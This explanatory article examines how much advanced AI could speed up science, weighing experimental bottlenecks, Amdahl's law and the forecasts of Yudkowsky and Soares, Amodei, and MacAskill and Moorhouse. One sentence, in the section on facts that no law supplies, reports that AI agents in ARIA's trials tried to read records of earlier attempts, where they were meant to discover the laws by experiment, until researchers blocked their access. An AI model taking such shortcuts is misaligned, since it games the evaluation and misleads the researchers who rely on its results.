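# Limits on how much advanced AI could speed up scientific research

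## How research proceeds and what it means to speed it up

Scientific research combines reasoning with observation, and the two can take very different amounts of time. A biologist may think of an explanation in an afternoon and then need two years of measurements to find out whether it is right. Artificial intelligence (AI) now does a good deal of the reasoning. Current systems summarise literature, propose hypotheses, write scientific software and analyse data. In mathematics, where a computer can check the result, they have solved problems that had been open for decades. Most sciences, however, cannot be done entirely on a computer. Chemists have to wait for reactions, biologists for cells to divide, and medical researchers for patients to recover or fall ill. How much a nearly unlimited supply of reasoning could speed up science depends on how these waits and the reasoning fit together.

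### The research cycle

A researcher starts from a question, usually one that earlier work left open, and forms a hypothesis, a possible answer definite enough to be wrong. The researcher then designs an experiment or a calculation whose outcome would count for or against the hypothesis, carries it out, analyses the data and checks whether they support the conclusion or could have come from a faulty instrument or chance. Other scientists look for mistakes and build on what survives. In practice, the steps do not always follow this order. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026), an analysis from Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, describes the work as a loop in which a failed experiment may expose a flaw in the design, and an unexpected result may send the researcher back to the literature for a new hypothesis.

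Most of these steps appear to be mental work. In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) divided biomedical research into nine tasks and classed only one, carrying out the experiment, as physical. They also asked eight senior researchers to each break down a project they had led to publication. The projects took 72 months on average, and the eight "cognitive" tasks took 73% of that time.

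That figure probably overstates the amount of thinking involved. Two of the eight cognitive tasks are ethics approval and publication, and most of the time in both is spent waiting for other people. In one study that Hebenstreit and colleagues cite, peer review (the checking of a paper by other experts before a journal accepts it) took 17 weeks, although each reviewer spent only about six hours on a paper per round. An AI that helped reviewers read faster would save some of those six hours, but to save the 17 weeks, journals would have to change how they work, perhaps by handing much of the reviewing to machines. Three of the eight researchers thought it plausible that publication could become around a hundred times faster.

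Part of the physical task is labour, such as preparing specimens, moving liquids and recording data, and robots can do much of it faster. The rest is waiting for the thing under study to respond. This waiting time, for a single experiment, is its latency. One of the surveyed researchers had to measure an effect three months after a treatment, and no amount of skill could shorten that wait.

### Steps in sequence and steps side by side

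Some research steps are serial, meaning that each needs the result of the one before it. Others are parallel, meaning that a laboratory with enough equipment can run them at the same time. Extra equipment and staff shorten parallel work but not a series of dependent steps.

Reports of fast automated laboratories often blur the difference between throughput, the number of results per day, and latency, the time it takes to get one result. Hebenstreit and colleagues describe an automated chemistry system that handled 16 samples in parallel and completed 688 experiments in eight days. By hand, at an estimated half a day each, the experiments would have taken nearly a year, so the system was about 40 times faster for the whole batch. But 688 experiments in groups of 16 make 43 groups, and if the machine ran around the clock, each group took about four and a half hours. A chemist who needed the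 result of one reaction before choosing the next would have gained far less than a factor of 40, because the machine raised throughput much more than it cut latency.

A laboratory can sometimes save time by running experiments in parallel instead of one after another. Suppose a project needs five experiments in a row, each with three possible outcomes, and each outcome calls for a different next experiment. Running every possible branch at once would take only as long as one experiment, but it would require 121 experiments (1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81) instead of five. The researchers would also have to foresee every outcome, and an unforeseen one would force them to start over.

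### Tasks, projects and fields

A speed-up is the old time to reach a result divided by the new time, so the number means little unless the result is specified. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite an AI system that wrote an encyclopaedia-style article in 8 minutes, while human editors report needing 10 to 40 hours. That is a speed-up of 75 to 300 for one task. They also cite a company that used AI to find a candidate drug for pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs, and had it ready for preclinical work in 18 months instead of at least five or six years. That is a speed-up of a little over 3 for one project, and it covers only the stages before human trials.

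OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, the company's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of work by AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) for every day of human work. OpenAI does not expect its overall progress to rise as fast as such measures, because the tasks that are hardest to automate take up a growing share of the researchers' effort and come to determine how fast the research goes.

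For a whole field, the result is a state of knowledge, such as understanding what causes a disease. A field can speed up more or less than the projects within it. It can speed up more because researchers can work on many projects at once. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues that many and perhaps most of the major discoveries in biology do not depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them in parallel.

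It can also be smaller. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Could AI slow science?*, point out that the yearly number of scientific papers grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while the available measures of progress stayed flat or fell. Those measures are rough, as they admit. One relies on citation patterns and fails to count AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, as a disruptive advance. Still, the growth in papers is too large to be a sensible measure of progress. Fields will also differ in pace. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) ties each field's pace to how far it can automate the checking of results, which favours mathematics and theoretical computer science at first.

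### Amdahl's law

The arithmetic of slow and fast steps comes from computer design. In 1967 the engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a program that can use them. If that part takes up a share *p* of the original time and becomes *s* times faster, the speed-up *S* of the whole is

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

However large *s* becomes, *S* never exceeds 1 / (1 − p). The steps that stay slow are the bottleneck.

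If a ten-month research cycle consists of four months of thinking and six months of experiment, making the thinking 1,000 times faster cuts the four months to about three hours. The experiment still takes six months, so the whole cycle takes 6.004 months, a speed-up of 10 / 6.004, or about 1.67. Infinitely fast thinking would give the same figure to two decimal places. Thinking only ten times faster would give 1.56, so most of the gain comes from the first tenfold increase.

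The estimated speed-up depends heavily on how much of what slows research AI is assumed to address. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, guesses that AI could address 90% of what slows pure mathematics, which would allow a tenfold speed-up, but only 30% of what slows commercial aviation, which would allow a speed-up of about 1.4 times. He offers these figures as illustrations and warns that they could change as AI improves.

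Hebenstreit and colleagues split the time more finely. In their example, a 36-month project consists of 24 months of cognitive work and 12 months of experiments, including three months of waiting for biological processes that nothing can speed up. Making the cognitive work 100 times faster shortens the project to 12.2 months, so it runs about 3 times faster overall. If robots also do the other nine months of laboratory work 25 times faster, the project takes 3.6 months, which is 10 times faster than the original. The biological waiting then makes up 83% of the project, up from 8%. The factors of 100 and 25 come from the upper range of published reports, mostly on selected tasks, and seven of the eight surveyed researchers thought the factor of 25 for carrying out experiments was too high.

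The formula does not identify the slow step. Amodei estimates that AI could make biology progress about ten times faster, and he attributes the limit to how long experiments take and the need to run some of them in sequence. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) derives the same factor of 10 from a split in which 90% of scientific labour is routine work that AI can speed up, including running experiments, and the remaining 10% is serial insight. These explanations imply very different remedies. Their agreement on the number is not evidence for either, because the 90/10 split was chosen to match it.

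The formula also treats the list of steps as fixed. A laboratory with plentiful AI reasoning might reorganise its work to rely less on the slow steps, which is why economists such as Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treat the strength of bottlenecks as varying between fields.

### Fewer cycles

Most projects take more than one cycle. Suppose a project needs five of the ten-month cycles above in sequence, for a total of 50 months. Faster thinking shortens each cycle, and better thinking might also reduce the number of cycles, because a researcher who chooses more informative experiments or learns more from each result needs fewer attempts. The two gains multiply because the project's total time is the number of cycles times the length of each.

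| What changes | Cycles in sequence | Total time | Speed-up of the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 50 months | 1 |
| Thinking is 1,000 times faster | 5 | 30 months | 1.67 |
| Experiments are better chosen, thinking is no faster | 2 | 20 months | 2.5 |
| Both | 2 | 12 months | 4.2 |
| Both, and one experiment is enough | 1 | 6 months | 8.3 |

Once thinking takes almost no time, the length of the project is the number of experiments in sequence multiplied by the latency of each. Reducing the number may increase the latency, since an experiment that settles more questions can take longer to build and run. If each of the two remaining experiments took nine months instead of six, the total would be 18 months and the speed-up about 2.8.

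Much of the dispute is therefore about how far the number of experimental cycles can fall. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of general relativity. Before astronomers tested Einstein's theory on new data from the 1919 solar eclipse, it had already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's could not, and a careful reasoner could have accepted it on that evidence. In such a case, another experiment adds little, and almost no further cycles are needed. Amodei accepts that intelligence can find ways around many experiments, but he expects some cycles to remain because people and machines alike must learn some facts by trying things out.

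### Simulation in place of experiment

Simulation could also shorten the six months of experiment by computing results that would otherwise have to be measured. If it replaced four of those months and took negligible time, and thinking were still 1,000 times faster, the ten-month cycle would take about two months. The speed-up would rise from 1.67 to 5.

A first-principles simulation uses the laws of physics to calculate how a particular system behaves, without any fitting to measurements of that system. It can in principle describe a material that nobody has ever made. For many systems, however, the computing time grows so quickly with size that researchers must approximate. A learned model is trained on measurements, or on the output of slower simulations, until it can predict the result for a new case, often in seconds. Its predictions are not guaranteed to be accurate for cases unlike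 its training examples, and if those examples came from an approximate simulation, it will tend to reproduce that simulation's errors.

Learned models also depend on years of slow work done beforehand. AlphaFold predicts in seconds a protein structure that once took a doctoral student an entire thesis to determine. Duraisamy estimates that its training data took perhaps 100,000 years of doctoral work to produce. He also notes that AI weather forecasting relies on more than 50 years of work on simulators and on methods for combining them with sensor data. Later users benefit from this work without having to repeat it, but a field without such data would have to collect it first.

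Even a good simulation usually narrows the choice of experiments but doesn't eliminate the need for them. DeBardeleben imagines a search for a material that can survive an extreme environment. AI agents propose 10,000 compositions, and simulations cut the list to 40. The program then picks six to synthesise but has enough instrument time to measure only two. The simulations save thousands of experiments, most of which a laboratory could never have run, but researchers still have to synthesise and measure the last few candidates to get the final answer.

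### Three expectations

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (If Anyone Builds It) expect a sufficiently intelligent AI to skip most experiments by learning more from existing data and finding faster tests. Amodei expects experiments to cause some delay however intelligent the AI is, but thinks enough work can run in parallel for AI to fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to add papers faster than it adds knowledge, and warn that the volume of new work could slow science.

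## The view that greater intelligence can replace most experiments

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that scientists need so many experiments partly because they learn so little from each one. In their view, a better reasoner would learn more from the same observations and have to wait for fewer new ones. They made this case in material accompanying their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), but Yudkowsky had presented its most extreme version years earlier in a short story.

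### An ideal reasoner and a falling apple

Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140. Stars begin to change brightness one at a time, about one a second, and people realise that the changes encode a grid of numbers. The grid takes a month and a half to arrive and contains about 4.2 million bits, or answers to yes-or-no questions. Physicists spend ten years on it and narrow the explanations to two. The first 128 bits of a second grid are enough for them to settle on one, that the grids are successive pictures of objects in five-dimensional space. The third grid shows how the objects accelerate, and the fifth looks almost exactly as the physicists expect.

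Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in his observations. An ideal reasoner, he writes, would give each hypothesis a probability and revise it correctly with every observation. If it watched a falling apple by webcam, it would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. It would be actively considering the theory, though perhaps not as the most likely hypothesis.

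He accepts that one more bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, and that a bit uncorrelated with a quantity carries no information about it. His standard for perfect inference is Solomonoff induction, a mathematical scheme that considers every hypothesis a computer program could express and favours shorter programs. It would take infinite computing power, so no real machine could carry it out. The scheme supports his claim that the limit on inference is far above human performance, but it does not show how close to that limit a real machine could get.

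AI systems from mid-2026 were well below the level of intelligence this view assumes. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, describes a test in which AI agents explored five simulated worlds, each with about five invented laws unlike those on Earth. The agents designed their own experiments and had up to 24 hours. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found all five laws of the chemistry world. In the physics, ecology and genetics worlds, neither GPT-5.5 nor Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash found more than three, even in the best of three attempts. Because the experiments were simulated, the agents had no cells or reactions to wait for. Their main limits were their choice of experiments and their reasoning about the results, which fits Yudkowsky's view. Scores had also risen steeply over the previous six months, and both companies have since released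 stronger models.

### Six ways round a slow test

On If Anyone Builds It, the website for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares concede that minds thinking a thousand times faster than people would not necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster. They illustrate this with an everyday case of Amdahl's law. If a three-hour shopping trip includes two hours on horseback, switching to a car ten times faster than the horse makes the whole trip only 2.5 times faster. They think this comparison overstates the limit, because a researcher can often replace an experiment with thought, while a shopper cannot replace the hour spent choosing groceries with faster driving. They list six ways to do this or to make experiments faster.

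Two of the six approaches avoid experiments altogether. In the first, a reasoner may realise that earlier observations already contain the answer. Their example is AI systems that learn to control robots, sometimes entirely in simulation, although such simulators rely on physics that people measured long ago. In the second, the reasoner takes its ten best guesses and builds a device that works whichever of them is right. They say engineers did this with GPS satellites, which had one clock programmed with Einstein's theory and another without it. This approach requires the right answer to be among the guesses, and it requires a single design that works for all of them. That second requirement can rule the approach out in medicine, because a patient cannot safely take ten drugs for ten possible causes of an illness.

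A laboratory can run many quick, unreliable tests in parallel instead of one slow, reliable test. If each of 21 independent tests is right 70% of the time, the majority result will be right about 97% of the time. The gain disappears if the tests share a flaw. For example, 21 experiments on mice will all mislead researchers if mice respond differently from people.

A laboratory can also combine several questions in one set of tests and work out the answers from the combined results. Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 samples is contaminated. The laboratory gives each sample a different ten-digit binary number and runs ten tests at once, the first on a mixture of all samples whose first digit is 1, the second on a mixture of those whose second digit is 1, and so on. Written in order, with 1 for a positive result and 0 for a negative one, the results give the number of the contaminated sample.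 Testing the samples one at a time could take as many as 999 tests. The limit that Yudkowsky describes rules out using fewer than ten, because nine yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 512 cases.

The remaining two shorten the experiment itself. One is to find a faster test that is about as reliable. A civilisation with spaceflight, they point out, could have tested general relativity in less than a day by checking clocks on satellites. The other is to build faster instruments. They imagine ordering a single bacterium with the genes to make every drug a researcher wants to try, or one that responds to radio signals so that an AI could direct it without waiting for laboratory staff. Both approaches require somebody to develop the equipment first. Nobody had satellites in 1919, and creating a radio-controlled bacterium would itself take many experiments.

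Yudkowsky and Soares don't estimate how much waiting would remain. They argue mainly from historical examples that it would be small.

### What Einstein already had

The main example is general relativity, which had explained Mercury's orbit before the 1919 eclipse. Observations during the eclipse confirmed the theory's prediction that the Sun's gravity bends starlight twice as much as Newton's theory implies. Yudkowsky and Soares say scientists had waited eight years for this test and that the wait blocked no real progress. In their view, scientists insist on new observations only because they are prone to hindsight bias and sometimes cheat.

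Einstein's wait for the eclipse was shorter than that, about three and a half years. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026), a position paper from Google DeepMind, dates his final equations to 25 November 1915. The argument does not depend on the length of the wait, and Yudkowsky had given a more careful version of it in an earlier essay, *Einstein's Arrogance*. Picking the right hypothesis out of 100 million takes about 27 bits of evidence. If Einstein had enough evidence to arrive at the right equations, having only just enough would be a strange coincidence, so he probably had far more than an ideal reasoner would need to be confident.

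This assumes that evidence alone led Einstein to his equations. A theorist can also guess correctly by luck, and those who guess wrong are mostly forgotten. Zahavy recounts that Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann published a different, incorrect set of equations in 1913, and that Einstein at first believed only details remained. They had considered equations close to the right ones but rejected them because they mistakenly concluded that these did not reduce to Newton's law where gravity is weak. Einstein took two years to return to that approach.

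The episode gives some support to both sides. A better reasoner could have spotted the mistake in 1913 and saved two years without any new experiment. But Einstein was wrongly confident in the theory in 1913, and he turned against it partly because it failed to match Mercury's measured orbit.

Einstein could rely on existing data because earlier scientists had spent more than two hundred years collecting it. General relativity builds on the fact that all bodies fall at the same rate whatever their mass. Newton checked this to one part in a thousand with pendulums, Laplace to one part in ten million, and the Hungarian physicist Loránd Eötvös to one part in a billion. In the late 19th century, Michelson and Morley found that the speed of light did not change with the Earth's motion. The unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit was only about 43 arcseconds, or a hundredth of a degree, per century,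 so astronomers needed long records of precise observations to detect it.

Zahavy draws a different lesson from the same history, arguing that language models cannot make the leap to new premises. Newton's theory fitted nearly all the data so well that a system looking for patterns would have had little reason to replace it. He thinks a current model could plausibly derive general relativity if it were given Einstein's physical assumptions of 1915. If he is right, what physicists lacked was an idea, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect greater intelligence to remedy that kind of shortage.

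Other problems also lack data. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026), by a theoretical physicist, notes that physicists already have several detailed frameworks for combining gravity with quantum mechanics but no experimental evidence to choose between them. AI is now adding to the candidates. According to IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026), the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran worked with GPT-6 Astra on an 83-page theory of gravity in empty space, published in November 2026. The theory recovers Einstein's equations at low energies, but any successful candidate must do this, so it cannot show which candidate is right.

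### The genome project and space probes

Yudkowsky and Soares also cite the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read the full sequence of human DNA. Its planners expected it to take 15 years and cost $3 billion. The project finished two years early and $300 million under budget, with most of the genome mapped in the last two years. *If Anyone Builds It* presents this as what happens when intelligent people keep working on whatever is slowing them down.

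The whole project took 13 years instead of the planned 15, a speed-up of about 1.15 times. The late acceleration was much larger. If at least half of the work took place in the last two years, the pace in those years was at least 5.5 times the average of the previous 11. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves attribute this to "improved methods and equipment". People had to invent both, so thought contributed to the acceleration, but it did so by producing faster ways to measure. Nobody worked out the sequence by reasoning from what was already known. The human genome has about three billion letters, each one of four kinds, so it would hold about six billion bits if it had no repetition or pattern, and people had to read most of that information from actual DNA.

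Space probes are better evidence that people can manage with fewer experiments. Software engineers try things constantly because they lose little when an attempt fails. Probe engineers would lose far more, so they plan for years, fit in as many experiments as possible, and include general-purpose instruments that they can direct from Earth when they have new ideas. The amount of trial and error in a field therefore depends partly on how much people lose when an attempt fails, and a mind that could think with very little time or effort would presumably do less of it. But probe engineers can plan this way because they know the relevant mechanics and materials well, and they still send instruments to find out what they don't know about the destination.

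### Observations that fit many theories

A computational physicist who writes as titotal disputed the claim about the falling apple, arguing that no amount of intelligence could derive Newton's law of gravity, let alone Einstein's, from a few frames of video. Two apples falling side by side don't visibly attract each other, because the pull between them is too weak. If they weighed 100 grams each and were half a metre apart, it would move each of them about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds, and a gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. The camera records a steady downward acceleration, which would look the same if the ground pulled everything equally, if the apples carried some unknown charge, or if the camera were in an accelerating spaceship.

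More footage would add little, because the twenty-first frame mostly repeats the first twenty. The gravitational attraction between two ordinary objects is also so weak that Henry Cavendish needed a special balance with a 160-kilogram ball, shielded from draughts, to detect it. The blogger titotal presents one picture of an apple and one of grass, then reveals that both are computer-generated. The software that made them contained neither Newton's theory of gravity nor general relativity, so a machine that deduced general relativity from the pictures would have been mistaken about where they came from.

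This refutes a stronger claim than the one Yudkowsky made. He wrote that the reasoner would consider general relativity, while titotal argues that it could not establish the theory. But the difference matters for the pace of research, because a reasoner considering a thousand theories still needs an observation that distinguishes between them, and useful observations often have to be made deliberately.

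### Facts that no law supplies

The physicist's second argument applies even to an AI that has read everything. Such a system could look up the laws of physics, but those laws do not describe any particular object. To predict the electrical behaviour of a given block of silicon, it would also have to know the block's impurities, temperature and pressure, and whether its atoms form a regular crystal. The laws are the same for every block, and only measuring this one, or knowing how somebody made it, supplies the rest. (Even for a perfect crystal, the calculation is too hard to do exactly.)

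Even a very intelligent AI cannot reliably infer a fact from data that contain too little information about it. Suppose an AI has chatted with someone for a week and must guess that person's password on the first try. The chat reveals the person's native language and perhaps their interests, which rules out some passwords. But a random string of ten lowercase letters and digits contains about 52 bits of information, and the chat may reveal nothing about any of them. Now suppose a note says that the password is the name of the person's first cat, and that a stranger named the cat 20 years ago, before the family adopted it. The AI would have to work out how someone it knows nothing about chose the name.

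Yudkowsky's theory has the same consequence, since he accepts that uncorrelated information is useless. The disagreement is over how many scientific facts are, like the cat's name, uncorrelated with the available data. Fundamental physics seems to have the fewest, because a few laws cover everything and each observation is evidence about all of them. Biology has far more facts that could have been different if evolution had gone another way.

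The best answer to titotal is that a researcher rarely needs to deduce the missing fact. A manufacturer who does not know what impurities a block of silicon contains can measure them or purify the silicon until they hardly matter. Someone who wants the cat's name can ask the family. AI agents already look for such shortcuts. In ARIA's early trials, some agents tried to read records of previous attempts instead of rediscovering the laws by experiment, and the researchers had to block their access. Facts about one case can also be correlated with facts about others, which is why AlphaFold can predict protein structures that nobody has measured.

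Asking, measuring and purifying are all ways of interacting with the world, so this answer makes observation easier but still requires it. It works well when the missing fact can be obtained quickly, as an impurity level usually can, but less well when the fact won't exist for years. For example, no one can observe whether a new drug damages the liver after five years of use until someone has taken it for five years. An AI could estimate the risk from similar drugs or look for early signs of harm in the blood, but both methods depend on doctors having followed earlier patients long enough to see whether harm developed.

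## The view that AI could fit a century of progress into a decade

Dario Amodei thinks much of the waiting that Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to avoid will remain, but he still expects biology to advance about ten times faster. He argued this in *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024, and other writers have since reached similar conclusions in different ways.

### What holds intelligence back

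Amodei's forecast covers the five to ten years after the arrival of what he calls powerful AI. He means a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, which can work alone on a task for days or weeks and can direct people or laboratory equipment through a computer. Its owners could run millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

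To estimate what those copies could achieve, Amodei borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots. Similarly, a field with plenty of intelligence may be short of something else, and he lists five candidates.

| Limiting factor | Example | How intelligence might get round it in time |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals develop at a fixed rate, and many experiments have to follow one another | Learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals |
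| Need for data | Particle physicists have many theories but too little data to choose between them | Build a bigger particle accelerator sooner |
| Intrinsic complexity | In a chaotic system, small errors grow so fast that far more computing power extends a forecast only slightly | Invent tools that isolate one effect from thousands of others, though chaos itself remains |
| Constraints from humans | Laws on clinical trials, people's habits, the behaviour of governments | Help to improve the trial system |
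| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | No way round |

Amodei expects these factors to limit AI heavily at first and less over time, because AI would also work on overcoming them. He thinks the main ones in biology are speed, data and complexity, and that they are connected. The chemistry of a cell is so complex that clean data about any one part are rare, and collecting them takes slow experiments. He therefore imagines powerful AI as a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, has robots or people carry them out, and invents new ways to measure, not only as a tool for analysing data that people have gathered.

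For the same reason, Amodei expects less than some others do from AI that builds better AI, since the extra intelligence would run into limits other than intelligence. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objected that nobody can be confident there is no way around these bottlenecks. Yudkowsky and Soares hold a similar position, whereas Amodei expects that finding ways around them will take years.

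### Why ten times and not a hundred

Amodei estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year and that these discoveries drive more than half of the field's progress. Most are ways to measure or alter living things precisely. His examples include CRISPR, a technique for editing genes, and optogenetics, which lets researchers make a neuron fire by shining light on it. Amodei guesses that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, and he bases his forecast of a century of progress in a decade on that guess.

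Ten times as many major discoveries would make biology as a whole move ten times faster only if the remaining work sped up too. If major discoveries account for half of all progress and the other half continued at its old pace, biology would move 5.5 times faster. Amodei expects the remaining work to speed up because he thinks most other advances in biology and medicine follow from the major discoveries.

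He uses past trends to suggest what a century of progress might bring. Death rates from cancer have been falling by about 2% a year, which would cut them by 87% over a hundred years, and he thinks a cut of 95% or more is possible. Life expectancy almost doubled in the 20th century, from about 40 to 75, so he suggests it could double again to 150. He grants that the earlier gain came mostly from preventing child deaths and that slowing ageing is a different problem. He adds that even if researchers succeeded within the decade, they might not know it by then.

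Amodei is very sceptical that AI could deliver a century of progress in one year, a speed-up of 100 times. Yet he is open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten years, which is a speed-up of at least 100 times. He can hold both views because he expects each line of research to have a fixed delay, set by rounds of experiment that no amount of intelligence can remove.

Suppose a major discovery needs four successive rounds of experiments, each lasting nine months. A project would then take three years, however intelligent the people or machines in charge. But laboratories could run a thousand such projects side by side and finish them all in the same three years. This would take a thousand sets of benches, instruments and animals, which are much harder to multiply than copies of an AI.

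### The evidence for more discoveries

The estimate depends on whether major discoveries in biology are rare because intelligence is scarce. Amodei's evidence for this is that the same few people often make several of these discoveries, that some could have been made years earlier, and that many do not depend on one another.

Repeated success is hard to explain by luck alone. If 100,000 biologists had equal chances of making each of 100 major discoveries, the probability that anyone would make two or more is about 5%. But their chances may be unequal for reasons other than intelligence. A first success, even a lucky one, brings money, equipment and gifted students, which make a second more likely. Amodei replies that successful projects are often scrappy or began as afterthoughts, so money cannot be the main cause. This is a reasonable point, but if cheap projects greatly outnumber expensive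 ones, many discoveries would come from them even if money helped. He gives no figures on discoverers or budgets that would distinguish the effect of skill from the effect of these advantages.

His example of a late discovery is CRISPR. He writes that biologists had known about this part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. They spent most of that time finding out what it was. Biologists reported the repeated DNA sequences in 1987 without knowing their purpose, and experiments showed only in 2007 that bacteria use them as a defence against viruses. An important clue was that the DNA between the repeats matched viral DNA, but in 1987 biologists had sequenced very few viruses. Once the function was clear, gene editing followed in about five years. A better reasoner might have noticed the match sooner and seen the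 use for editing almost at once, which would have saved several years but probably far fewer than 25.

Missing tools can make other discoveries look overdue too. In *Levers for Biological Progress* (2024), Niko McCarty gives the example of glycoRNAs, RNA molecules with sugars attached, which biologists found only recently because their methods for studying RNA had been filtering them out. Amodei mentions discoveries, such as mRNA vaccines, that came late because other scientists did not support them. Somebody already had the idea in that case, so more ideas would not have helped, though better judgement about which ideas to fund might have.

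Some of Amodei's examples do not fit his claim that many, perhaps most, discoveries are independent. Designing an mRNA vaccine requires the virus's genetic sequence, and aiming CRISPR at a gene requires that gene's sequence, so both build on DNA sequencing. If each discovery involves a three-year delay, a decade has room for a chain of only three discoveries that each depend on the last. If a century of ordinary progress contains chains of ten, parallel work alone cannot compress it into a decade. AI would also have to shorten the delays or find routes with fewer steps.

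### Growth in research effort

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025) also conclude that AI could fit a century of progress into a decade, but they mean technology as a whole and don't single out any discoveries. They measure research effort, the total amount of thinking that goes into research. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. They express AI research effort as the number of human researchers needed to do the same work, and in early 2025 they estimated that it was growing at least 25-fold a year. This estimate combines two trends: the computing power available to run AI was growing 2.5-fold a year, and the computing needed to run an AI of a given ability was falling to about a tenth of its previous level each year. A 25-fold increase is growth of 2,400%, about 600 times the human rate.

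While AI does only a small share of research, this growth has little effect on total research effort. Once AI contributes as much as all human researchers combined, total effort grows at roughly the same rate as AI's contribution. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI is likely to reach that point within two decades and could do so much sooner.

The model includes two kinds of diminishing returns. Researchers tend to make the easier discoveries first, so keeping up the same pace takes more and more effort. And when many people work at the same time, they often duplicate one another's work or get in one another's way. With both effects included, fitting a century of progress into a decade requires research effort to grow about 600-fold over those ten years, which means nearly doubling every year.

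A rough calculation gives a similar figure. At 4% a year, research effort would grow about 50-fold over an ordinary century. By the end of a decade that made the same progress, solving problems at the usual pace would take about 50 times as much effort as at the start, and solving them ten times as fast would take about 500 times as much.

In their conservative scenario, developers can no longer enlarge training runs by the time AI matches human researchers, and AI does not speed up its own improvement. AI research effort then grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold over the following decade. (They write ten billion-fold in one passage, but five to the tenth power is about ten million.) In their model, this growth produces more than 300 years of progress. In the aggressive scenario, AI improves its own software and effort grows 100 trillion-fold.

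Returns to research effort diminish severely. Raising effort from 600-fold to ten million-fold, a further 17,000-fold increase, adds only a little over two centuries of progress. These diminishing returns also make the forecast less sensitive to error, because effort could fall short of the conservative scenario by a factor of 10,000 and still be enough for a century of progress.

So far, thinking is the only input in the model. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that research also needs laboratories, manual work and experiments that take time, so they add a margin. They round the required growth up to 1,000-fold, then multiply by ten. The resulting 10,000-fold is still far below ten-million-fold.

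They defend the margin partly by pointing out that overall progress is an average across fields. A century's worth could come from mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation, even if medicine made no progress. In laboratory sciences, AI could devote the equivalent of millions of years of human work to choosing the best experiments and analysing the results, and could also reuse old data. The high value of each experiment would encourage people to run more of them, at first with human staff and later with robots.

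Multiplying the requirement by ten to allow for slow experiments assumes that enough extra thought can always make up for them. That assumption fails if experiments are a strict bottleneck. In the earlier example of a ten-month research cycle, the six months of experiment cap the speed-up at 1.67 whether the amount of thinking rises 10,000-fold or ten million-fold. Economic models such as Benjamin Jones's address how far extra thought can compensate for slow experiments.

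The point about averages is sounder, but it changes the meaning of the forecast. A century of progress mostly in mathematics and computing could leave Alzheimer's disease untreated. Amodei's forecast is specifically about biology and medicine, so faster progress in other fields cannot compensate for slower progress in those two.

### More researchers and quicker theories

*A golden age of science is coming*, by the economics writer Noah Smith (2026), adds a reason to think that AI researchers would contribute more than the same number of additional human researchers. When a country expands its research workforce, it eventually has to recruit less able people. Smith cites an estimate by Ekerdt and Wu that this lowered the average ability of American researchers by 37% to 53%. Copies of an AI do not get worse as their number grows, and they do not need decades of training to reach the frontier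 of a field.

If Ekerdt and Wu are right, discoveries have become harder to make by less than the fall in output per researcher suggests, and MacAskill and Moorhouse's 600-fold requirement may be too high. The correction would be modest, however, because if researchers' average ability fell by about half, that accounts for only a factor of two.

Smith also expects AI to cut the time between an experiment and the theory that explains it by at least 90%. Max Planck needed a couple of years to explain the spectrum of light from hot bodies, and Watson and Crick took about a year to work out the shape of DNA once they had the data. These examples suggest a limited gain. If Watson and Crick had needed one month, biologists would have had the double helix eleven months earlier. Some fields could gain much more. The full quantum theory took decades longer to develop, although part of that time was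 spent on new experiments.

He has stronger evidence that AI can save time on reading and analysis. OpenAI gave thousands of AI agents an atlas of how mouse brain cells change when researchers disable particular genes. Each agent examined one change, searched the literature and proposed an explanation. OpenAI's team estimated that people working through the changes one at a time would need months to a year for comparable work. The agents repeated some known findings and added new leads, which laboratories still have to test.

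### What Amodei has said since

Amodei has repeated the tenfold estimate several times, while acknowledging that nothing like it has happened yet. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, he said the main obstacles were the physical world and the bureaucracy of human institutions, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*. A year later, in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), he said the "country of geniuses" was only a few years away.

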